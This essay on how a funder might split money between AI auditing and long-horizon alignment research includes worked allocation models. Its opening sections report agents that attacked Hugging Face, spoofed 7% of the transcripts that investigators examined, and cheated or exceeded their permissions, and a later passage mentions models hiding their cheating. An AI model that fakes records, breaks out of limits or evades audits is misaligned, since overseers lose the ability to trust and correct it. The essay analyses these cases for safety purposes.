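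The incident also weakened the common assumption that a safety plan can rely on people reading transcripts of what agents did. noze reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. In January, Brundage and colleagues thought AI systems were at least a few months away from being able to undermine audits through very sophisticated scheming. The faked transcripts don't prove that this has happened, since the agents weren't being audited, but they make it risky to rely on transcripts alone.

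Researchers need a longer investigation to learn more. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR, a group that evaluates AI models, thinks investigators should establish whether the agents deceived people, whether they would have done anything worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. METR's own team had six days at OpenAI's offices, but it thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months.

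Researchers also depend on what the company discloses. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the investigation's conclusions. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that the company still hadn't disclosed everything. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* criticises OpenAI's own report for quoting almost none of the models' reasoning. Without that reasoning, outside researchers can't easily tell whether the agents recognised that they were breaking rules.

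### Redwood in the accounts

The investigation also shows that counting money by category can be misleading. A table like Olson's would put the whole budget of Redwood Research, an AI control group supported by Coefficient Giving, under existential risk. But Stan describes Redwood as one of the two groups OpenAI brought in after the intrusion. Ryan Greenblatt, a Redwood researcher who had argued in April that current AI systems already seemed misaligned, joined two METR employees at OpenAI's offices.

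noze reports that the investigators worked without payment. Someone who sorted grants by their stated purpose would therefore record millions of dollars for a speculative hazard and nothing for this examination of a documented one. If the Redwood grant had taken money from an auditing group, she would count the auditing that was lost and miss the auditing that the grant made possible.

She could count hours instead of dollars, but then Redwood's contribution would look tiny, because one researcher spent at most a few days on site. The grant mostly paid for years of work on untrustworthy AI, so the researcher already knew what to look for. Not every long-horizon grant produces someone like that. A mathematician who studies the theory of learning would probably have been less useful at OpenAI that week.

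Public bodies can be just as hard to classify. UK AISI, the AI Security Institute, tests new models and also runs the Alignment Project.

### Competition for people and access

Work that needs the same skills is also likely to compete for the same people. Resolution's founders concede that they may add to the shortage of experienced researchers. The founding team includes the AI Security Institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and members of its alignment team. The institute may have lost advice that would have improved its tests, though it probably lost mostly alignment research.

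Auditors and alignment researchers both need computing power, which money can buy, and access to the newest models, which is harder to get. Resolution predicts that some developers will withhold their most advanced models from outside groups without strong security. Suppose a developer trusts only ten outsiders with an unreleased model. Each place given to an alignment researcher leaves one fewer for auditors, so d is 1 for access, even if both budgets are growing. More money would help only if it paid for security good enough to persuade the developer to admit more people.

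A weak audit can also reduce demand for deeper research. In a hypothetical first-level audit described by Brundage and colleagues, an auditor tests a system for three weeks and finds no evidence that it could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. A minister who hears only that the model passed its audit may see no reason to fund research on abilities that three weeks of testing would miss. Financial auditors face a similar problem, because the public tends to believe that a clean audit rules out fraud. In the reversed argument, this would make e positive, since money for auditing would shrink speculative work.

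Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* argues the opposite, that visible short-term benefits can help sustain long-term investment, which would make e negative. Both effects are plausible and could occur together, but neither view comes with a measurement. An auditor can at least make the first effect less likely by stating clearly what she could not establish, which would also give researchers a list of problems to work on.

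Müller and Spielkamp accept that accountability work and long-term safety research could in theory inform each other. They think this stops happening when longtermists treat existential risk as categorically more important than present harm. That is a reasonable worry about how a longtermist funder would choose grants. But longtermist beliefs don't make the finished research less useful, because an auditor can use a test for hidden abilities whatever its inventor thinks about future generations.

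### Whether present systems reveal future problems

How much auditing and long-horizon research help each other also depends on how similar future AI systems will be to present ones. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that warnings of extinction are sincere but wrong, and make AI less safe. They think AI mainly amplifies existing risks, and want society to become more resilient to them.

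Narayanan and Kapoor don't think funders should wait for a disaster. One of their examples is pandemic preparation, which a 2019 report estimated would cost most countries only $1 to $2 per person a year. Governments have largely ignored such advice. Narayanan and Kapoor also want more study of failures that could disable the whole internet for a long time, though none has happened. So they divide hazards by how well people understand the causes, not by whether the harm has already occurred.

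Breakthrough Journal compares tests of AI models to test flights, in which engineers push a prototype to extremes to see how it fails. It notes that every prominent incident involved models in training or under test, and sees no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial products with reasonable safeguards. The comparison is useful, but a test flight that damages someone else's property is also an accident. Tech Policy Press describes how early aviation inspections developed into today's strict rules over decades of learning from failures. That approach works if people survive each failure and have time to learn from it before the next one.

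Resolution's founders plan experiments too, but they doubt that testing is enough. Developers can observe how a model behaves in settings they control, but the founders want reasons to believe that good behaviour will continue in a far more capable system carrying out long tasks in the outside world. They describe most of the AI companies' methods as reactive, because the methods work but come with no explanation of when they will stop working. OpenAI gave a similar reason for funding outside alignment research, saying that if the main methods don't scale as expected, the field will need foundational work that doesn't share their weaknesses.

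The case for theory has two weaknesses. Resolution's founders admit that they know of no approach that is highly likely to succeed on its own. And if a theorist predicts problems that will appear only in much more capable systems, no test of a current system can prove her wrong. Her work could still help auditors if it showed that a certain kind of test can't detect a certain kind of failure. Resolution says it will look for solutions and also for evidence of why alignment is hard.

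An experiment could help decide between the two views. Before a developer trains its next model, auditors could use tests of the current one to predict how often the new one will cheat or exceed its permissions. If the predictions were accurate over several generations of models, and fixes for one generation kept working in the next, Narayanan, Kapoor and the Breakthrough writers would have strong evidence for their view. Resolution's founders would have better evidence for theirs if a serious failure appeared in a more capable model after weaker models had passed the same tests, especially if a theory had predicted it.

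The summer's evidence is mixed. The misbehaviour emerged more than two months before the intrusion, so people had a chance to notice it. OpenAI describes the main model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had released to the public, so size alone doesn't explain what went wrong. Both facts suggest that people can find such problems by studying current systems. But one of the investigators wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the attack was a major warning and might be the last. If she is right, developers can't count on learning from one failure at a time.

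The disagreement over OpenAI's response could become a further test. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* argues that the company wrongly treats the problem as mostly ordinary. If OpenAI stops rewarding cheating and its later models stop breaking out, the ordinary explanation will look much more plausible. If later models keep cheating but hide it more carefully, Resolution's founders will have been right to distrust good test results, though auditors using today's methods might not be able to tell which of these had happened.

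## Dividing a budget between auditing and long-horizon research

A funder who wants to pay for both auditing and long-horizon research has to decide how much to give each. The standard rule in economics is to equalise marginal returns, which means giving each dollar to the use where it will do more good. Returns diminish as a use gets more money, so the funder stops favouring the better use once the next dollar would do as much good in the other. GiveWell applies a version of this rule by setting a bar for cost-effectiveness, and Reid reports that its new malaria partnership will support only programmes that clear the bar.

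### A budget of $100 million

Suppose a funder has $100 million to divide, and others already spend $50 million on auditing and $150 million on long-horizon research. Suppose also that returns are logarithmic in total spending, so every doubling does the same amount of good. Going from $50 million to $100 million is then worth as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) argues that this pattern suits problems of unknown difficulty. If a solution might cost anywhere from $1 million to $1 billion, each doubling of the budget has roughly the same chance of producing it.

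Let w be the weight of research relative to auditing. At w = 2, doubling all research spending does twice as much good as doubling all auditing. The split then follows in five steps, with all sums in millions of dollars:

1. If the funder gives x to auditing, total spending is A = 50 + x on auditing and R = 250 − x on research.
2. The good done is ln A + w × ln R.
3. The next million does about 1/A of good in auditing and w/R in research.
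4. These are equal when R = w × A. Since A and R always add up to 300, A = 300 ÷ (1 + w).
5. Her grant to auditing is therefore x = 300 ÷ (1 + w) − 50. If the result is below 0 she gives auditing nothing, and if it is above 100 she gives it everything.

| w | Total auditing | Her grant to auditing | Her grant to research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $150 million | $100 million | $0 |
| 2 | $100 million | $50 million | $50 million |
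| 5 | $50 million | $0 | $100 million |

At w = 1 she weights the two kinds of work equally, but she gives her whole budget to auditing because others have already put three times as much money into research as into auditing. Before she spends anything, another dollar for research would do only a third as much good as another dollar for auditing.

The formula treats the two kinds of work as independent. If research also makes audits more useful, as research on rare failures might, she should count that benefit in w.

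### Research that arrives too late

So far we have assumed that the research is useful as soon as she pays for it. Now suppose that w is 5 if the results arrive before the hazard does, and 0 if they arrive after it. The hazard has the same chance of arriving every year, about 13%, which gives a median wait of five years. The chance that a project with a lead time of L years finishes in time is 0.5 to the power L/5.

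With a four-year lead time, that chance is 0.5^0.8, or 57.4%. The expected weight of research falls from 5 to 5 × 0.574 = 2.87. Total spending on auditing should then be 300 ÷ 3.87 = $77.5 million, and since others already provide $50 million, she should add $27.5 million.

| Lead time | Chance of finishing in time | Expected w | Her grant to auditing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 5 | $0 |
| 4 years | 57% | 2.87 | $27.5 million |
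| 8 years | 33% | 1.65 | $63.2 million |

Only the ratio of lead time to median wait matters here, so if the median were ten years, an eight-year project would be treated the same way as a four-year project is in the table.

The split depends heavily on the assumption that the hazard has a constant yearly chance of arriving. If everyone knew that it would arrive in exactly six years, a four-year research project would be certain to finish in time and would get the whole budget. An eight-year project would finish too late, so all the money would go to auditing.

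The calculation also favors auditing by assuming that audits produce benefits immediately. That assumption is reasonable for a three-week test of an existing model, but the most thorough audits need methods that nobody has finished developing.

### When another funder reacts

Suppose the funder plans for a four-year lead time and announces her $27.5 million grant for auditing. Another funder decides that auditing now has enough support, withdraws $20 million from it and spends the money outside AI. Others then provide $30 million for auditing, and total spending falls from $300 million to $280 million. Total auditing funding should be 280 ÷ 3.87 = $72.3 million, so her grant has to rise to $42.3 million. With an eight-year lead time, her grant would rise from $63.2 million to $75.7 million.

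That is the right answer if the other funder has already left and won't come back. If she knows in advance that any auditing grant will drive him away, she also has to consider giving auditing nothing. In the four-year case, her $42.3 million would raise total auditing funding only from $50 million to $72.3 million, because $20 million of it replaces his money, while research would lose the full $42.3 million. In the units of step 2, auditing gains 0.37 and research loses 0.53, so she should give everything to research. In the eight-year case, auditing gains 0.75 and research loses 0.59, so the grant is still worth making.

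She could avoid the problem by making her grant conditional on the other funder keeping up his spending, as Congress did with the fees that drug companies pay the FDA.

She should also allow for money that hasn't arrived yet. At w = 2 and with no delay, she would give auditing $50 million. If she expects new donors to add $100 million to research, she should give auditing $83.3 million. The essay *We need unhobbled donors* suggests that if much larger funders are coming, current ones should start new projects and let the newcomers expand them. That would favour founding audit firms a few years before anyone can pay for them on a large scale.

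### Early work and late work

People have argued for more than a decade about how much safety research to do in advance. In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gave a strong reason to wait, which he called nearsightedness. The further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what would help. A researcher might spend ten years making one kind of AI safer, then find she had picked the wrong kind or that mainstream researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done then had less than a tenth of the value it would have later.

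Other work gains from an early start. Discovering that the field is heading in the wrong direction saves more effort the sooner it happens, and recruiting colleagues or raising money early provides more help later. Ord thought such work could be ten times as valuable if done early, so he recommended it for the following decade, with more of the specific research to come afterwards. He relied on a survey in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. That decade is now over, so under his schedule more of the specific research should happen now.

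Ord also mentioned serial depth, meaning that some research has to be done in sequence, just as builders can't put up the second storey of a skyscraper before the first. A funder can't shorten an eight-year project of this kind to four years by doubling its budget. He was least sure of this point, and the business examples he knew of suggested a delay of only a couple of years.

Cotton-Barratt, then a colleague of Ord's at the Future of Humanity Institute, gave a reason to do specific research early even if AI is probably far off. If the hazard comes soon, few people will have worked on it by then, so each extra researcher makes more difference. In the worked case, others might have spent $150 million on research by the time an early hazard arrives, but $600 million by the time a late one does. The next dollar then does four times as much good in the early case, so a funder should prepare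 for the early hazard as long as it is more than a quarter as likely as the late one.

He compared safety work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years of 2015 with work aimed at AI arriving in the 50 years after that. His first model multiplies three ratios, for which he used the median guesses of researchers at the institute:

- Early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival.
- Work done now was 1.5 times as relevant to the early case, because people could see it more clearly.
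- The late case would receive 10 times as much work in total.

The product is 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so work on the early case was about three times as valuable as work on the late case. Cotton-Barratt's second model assumed that work attracts more work at a steady rate of growth. The comparison then depended on how much work each case had already received, and he guessed that the late case had received three times as much. That gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on the late case was about 1.5 times as valuable. He thought the truth lay between the two results.

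Both authors wrote mainly about labour. A funder with money can also invest it and spend more later. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a model of a single funder who controls all the money for reducing AI risk. Each year she spends some of it on research and some on influence over AI developers, and invests the rest. Her aim is to make it as likely as possible that the arrival of AGI, AI with roughly human-level general ability, goes well. These are the approximate shares of her capital that she should have spent each year until 2030:

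| Difficulty of making AGI safe | AGI expected in 2030 | In 2040 | In 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5–6.5% |

Cook and Corlouer concluded that donors, who were spending at most about 3% a year at the time, should spend faster. Even so, the funder in the middle of the table would spend only $12 million of a $100 million endowment in the first year. The recommended spending rate for the most difficult problem is the highest if AGI is near and the lowest if it is far away.

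This is because they model success with an S-shaped curve instead of logarithmic returns. The first money achieves little, the middle part achieves a lot and the last part achieves little again. A funder who can't reach the steep middle soon should save until she can. Equalizing marginal returns is a poor guide on the flat early part of the curve, where spending achieves little unless the total reaches the steep part. If useful alignment theory takes $400 million and anything less produces nothing, our funder's $100 million, added to $150 million from others, would be wasted whatever the value of w.

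Saving also helps if there is a warning. In the model, a six-month warning during which the funder could spend a tenth of her money improved the outcome by 36%. A year's warning during which she could spend a fifth improved it by 56%.

These estimates are fragile. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, using an earlier model, recommends spending no more than 5% a year even if AGI is coming soon, a seventh of the highest figure in the table. Cook and Corlouer admit that their model handles other people's research poorly, which matters most if AGI is far away. In their results, spending also peaks after the most likely year for AGI to arrive. A commenter on the forum version of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* found this so counterintuitive that he wondered whether it refuted the model. The late peak doesn't necessarily refute it, because a quickly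 growing fund can afford much more later, but it would be awkward advice for anyone who expects AGI in 2030.

### Shorter forecasts and automated research

Many people in AI safety now plan for much earlier dates than Ord did. If the median wait in the worked case were two years instead of five, a four-year project's chance of finishing in time would fall to 25%, auditing's share would rise from $27.5 million to $83.3 million, and research that takes eight years would get nothing.

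Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) warns against concentrating on the earliest scenario. It compares full automation of AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. A 2027 date would leave too few trained people and established projects to use tens of billions of dollars well, and too little time to build more. Forethought therefore thinks experienced researchers can probably do most to prevent an AI takeover in the 2027 scenario, but that money probably goes further if the date is nearer 2035. It describes these conclusions as rough, but they still show that a funder shouldn't simply copy the priorities of the researchers she supports.

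Automated safety research could shorten the lead time. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten known faults, such as deception and giving in to a user's false beliefs, in small language models. Five copies of the model worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed and tested training methods, and built on those that scored best. For all ten faults, the leading method also improved scores on a test the copies had never seen.

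Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas on seven of the faults, and the automated researchers beat the best human idea on all seven. For deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, while the human researchers closed 20%. An automated researcher cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human.

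The comparison favors the machines because each person had at most eight hours and couldn't revise an idea after seeing how it did, while the automated result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Two of the three authors also work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. But the result is good evidence that automation can speed up research on faults that people already know how to measure.

The low price of research doesn't change the split. If every research dollar buys ten times as much work, R becomes 10R in the formula, and ln(10R) is ln R plus a constant. The value of the next dollar stays the same because it buys ten times as much work, but each unit of work is worth a tenth as much. However, if automation cuts the lead time from eight years to four, auditing's share falls from $63.2 million to $27.5 million.

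Unreliable results can cancel that gain. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that much alignment research has no clear test of success, and that human judgement of it is often wrong in systematic ways. Researchers can't safely release a powerful system to see whether it misbehaves, so they have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests, and judge how much those reveal. AI systems trained to win human approval will tend to make the mistakes that human reviewers miss. Many copies of one model may also share a blind spot.

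Suppose automation cuts the lead time from eight years to four, but half of the results are wrong and nobody can tell which. The expected weight falls to 1.44 and auditing should get $73.2 million, more than it got when the research took eight years and was sound. This calculation still assumes that a wrong result is merely useless, when it would do harm if it persuaded a developer to release a dangerous system.

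Automation may also make the hazard arrive sooner. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that most research on making AI more capable will become ten times faster before safety research does, mainly because its success is easier to measure. The forecast is based on about a week of thinking. If automation cut the safety project from eight years to six and the median wait for the hazard from five years to two and a half, the chance of finishing in time would fall from 33% to 19%, and auditing would get the whole budget.

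*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* defends slow research on the grounds that an unfinished theory can still be useful. AI systems could take it over, and the more progress people have made, the better they can direct that work. One commenter answered that short timelines still make such research perhaps ten times less useful. In the eight-year case, auditing's share should fall from $63.2 million to $50.5 million if late research keeps a tenth of its value, and to $19.4 million if it keeps half. The argument is therefore serious for a funder who trusts AI systems to finish the work, but Bowkis and colleagues doubt that step.

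### Floors, worldviews, stages and pooled judgement

A funder who doesn't want to estimate w could guarantee each side a minimum. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) lists several such minimums for safety as a whole. OpenAI promised in 2023 to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured on aligning superintelligence, over four years. Bengio and colleagues asked in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

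Floors can protect our funder against misjudging w, and she may lose little by using them. If she guarantees each side 20% of her budget and w turns out to be 5, she gives auditing $20 million that she should have spent on research. An 8% rise in total auditing would make up for the loss. If w turns out to be 1, she gives research money that she should have spent on auditing, and a 2% rise would make up for that.

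But a floor under her own budget doesn't stop other donors from leaving. Staff can also meet it by relabelling, for example counting an interpretability project as auditing one year and research the next. And a constant share may be badly timed. In Gan's model of a single AI company, spending a constant 15% of computing power on safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe from an assumed 75% to 58%. Spending more of it early lowers the chance to 51%, at the same total cost to customers, because early knowledge reduces all the remaining danger. Gan presents these figures as a scenario rather than a forecast.

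Another approach is worldview diversification, which Karnofsky proposed for Open Philanthropy in 2016. The funder divides the budget among the broad views she finds plausible and spends each share according to that view's priorities. Suppose she puts 60% credence in w = 1 and 40% in w = 5. If she averages them, w is 2.6 and auditing gets $33.3 million. If she divides the budget by credence instead, she spends $60 million on auditing under the first view and $40 million on research under the second.

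The main advantage of diversification is that an unlikely view can't determine the whole budget just because it assigns a very large value to research. If a funder has 99% credence in w = 1 and 1% in w = 1,000, the average is about 11, so research would get everything because of a view she almost entirely rejects. Under diversification, only $1 million is allocated according to that view. But diversification ignores how much is at stake under each view, so if the unlikely view is right, she has badly underfunded research. Fixed shares can also waste money within a year. If the manager of the auditing share can find only $40 million of competent work, she may spend the other $20 million on weak projects, even though both sides would do better if she lent it to research and was repaid later.

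Staged grants postpone part of the decision. *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety*, by a member of the AI safety group Apollo Research, proposes a first grant of, say, $5 million for a year. The funder and the team agree beforehand on what evidence would justify more, such as a graph showing that a measure of safety keeps improving as spending rises. If the team produces that evidence, the next grant is $14 million, and the third is $108 million. If teams learn to raise the measure without making anything safer, the funder should probably stop.

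If 30% of teams passed the first stage and half of those passed the second, the average cost per team would be $5 million + 0.3 × $14 million + 0.15 × $108 million, or $25.4 million, compared with $127 million for funding every team to the end. The funder would also see results from the first two stages before committing the $108 million. However, the last stage costs more than her whole budget, so she would need partners who had agreed in advance to help fund it. Stages also favour research that produces results within a year. A theorist eight years from a usable result would fail the first stage even if her work were the most valuable.

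Pooled evaluation replaces a single estimate of w with several people's judgements. The S-process, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund uses, works roughly like this:

1. Each evaluator draws a curve for every applicant to show how much good the next dollar would do at each level of funding.
2. The evaluators take turns giving money to whichever applicant is highest on their own curves at that point.
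3. As an applicant receives money, everyone moves along its curve, so its next dollar is worth less.

This is the rule of equal marginal returns with more than one evaluator. Suppose our funder divides her $100 million equally between two evaluators, one who thinks w is 1 and one who thinks it is 5. The first spends all $50 million on auditing, and the second spends all $50 million on research. The resulting split would be correct if w were 2, though neither evaluator thinks it is.

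*Introducing Lightcone Commons* (Zvi, 2026) describes a new platform that opens the S-process to other donors, with about $20 million expected in its first round. Zvi has been an evaluator four times and thinks well of the process, but reports that it is under strain. In 2026 each evaluator was supposed to spend 30 hours on more than 200 applications, or about nine minutes on each. The new platform lets evaluators ignore applications outside their field.

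Evaluators can also exploit the turn-taking. If two evaluators like the same project, each can draw a low curve for it and hope the other funds it. Zvi thinks anyone who tried this would be easy to catch. A harder problem is that each curve has to combine many conflicting considerations. An evaluator who compares an audit of hiring software with a theorem about learning has to use some value of w to draw her curves, even if she never writes it down.

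### When the weight is only a guess

The strongest objection to optimising at all is that the answer only reflects the funder's own choice of w. Raising w from 1 to 5 takes auditing from the whole budget to nothing, and nobody has evidence that could distinguish between those values. A funder who already prefers research will find 5 reasonable, and the algebra will then make her preference look like a result. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises a related objection to the argument that too little preparation is worse than too much. Taken to extremes, that argument can justify almost any amount of precautionary spending.

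Cotton-Barratt's guesses vary widely, even though they came from colleagues at one institute, who probably agreed more than most people would. Multiplying the lowest guess for each of his three ratios makes work on early AI 0.12 times as valuable as work on late AI, while multiplying the highest makes it 153 times as valuable. He noted that switching from one person's estimates to another's might reverse the conclusion.

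A defender can reply that a funder who refuses to estimate w still acts as if she had chosen a value for it. If she splits her $100 million equally because she can't decide, she makes the choice that would be right at w = 2. Writing down an estimate at least lets other people dispute it.

That is a good reason to do the calculation, but not to trust its answer. A more modest use is to look for a split that isn't badly wrong anywhere in the plausible range. The table gives the loss from each choice as the percentage rise in total auditing that would make up for it:

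| Her grant to auditing | Loss if w is 1 | Loss if w is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 80% | None |
| $34 million | 24% | 24% |
| $50 million | 12.5% | 53% |
| $100 million | None | 329% |

Giving auditing $34 million follows the rule economists call minimax regret, which makes the worst case as mild as possible. Gan uses the same rule to choose fixed shares of computing power before anyone knows how well safety research works. In Gan's model, committing early does little harm unless the safety research also makes AI more capable.

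The rule requires a range for w, and that range is also a guess. If w could be as high as 50 instead of 5, the auditing grant that minimises the worst loss falls from $34 million to about $3 million. The objection therefore succeeds against anyone who presents $34 million as the right answer, but it is weaker against choices that hardly depend on w. For example, a better method for estimating rare failures would help auditors next year and theorists after that, so the funder can support it before deciding how to divide the rest.
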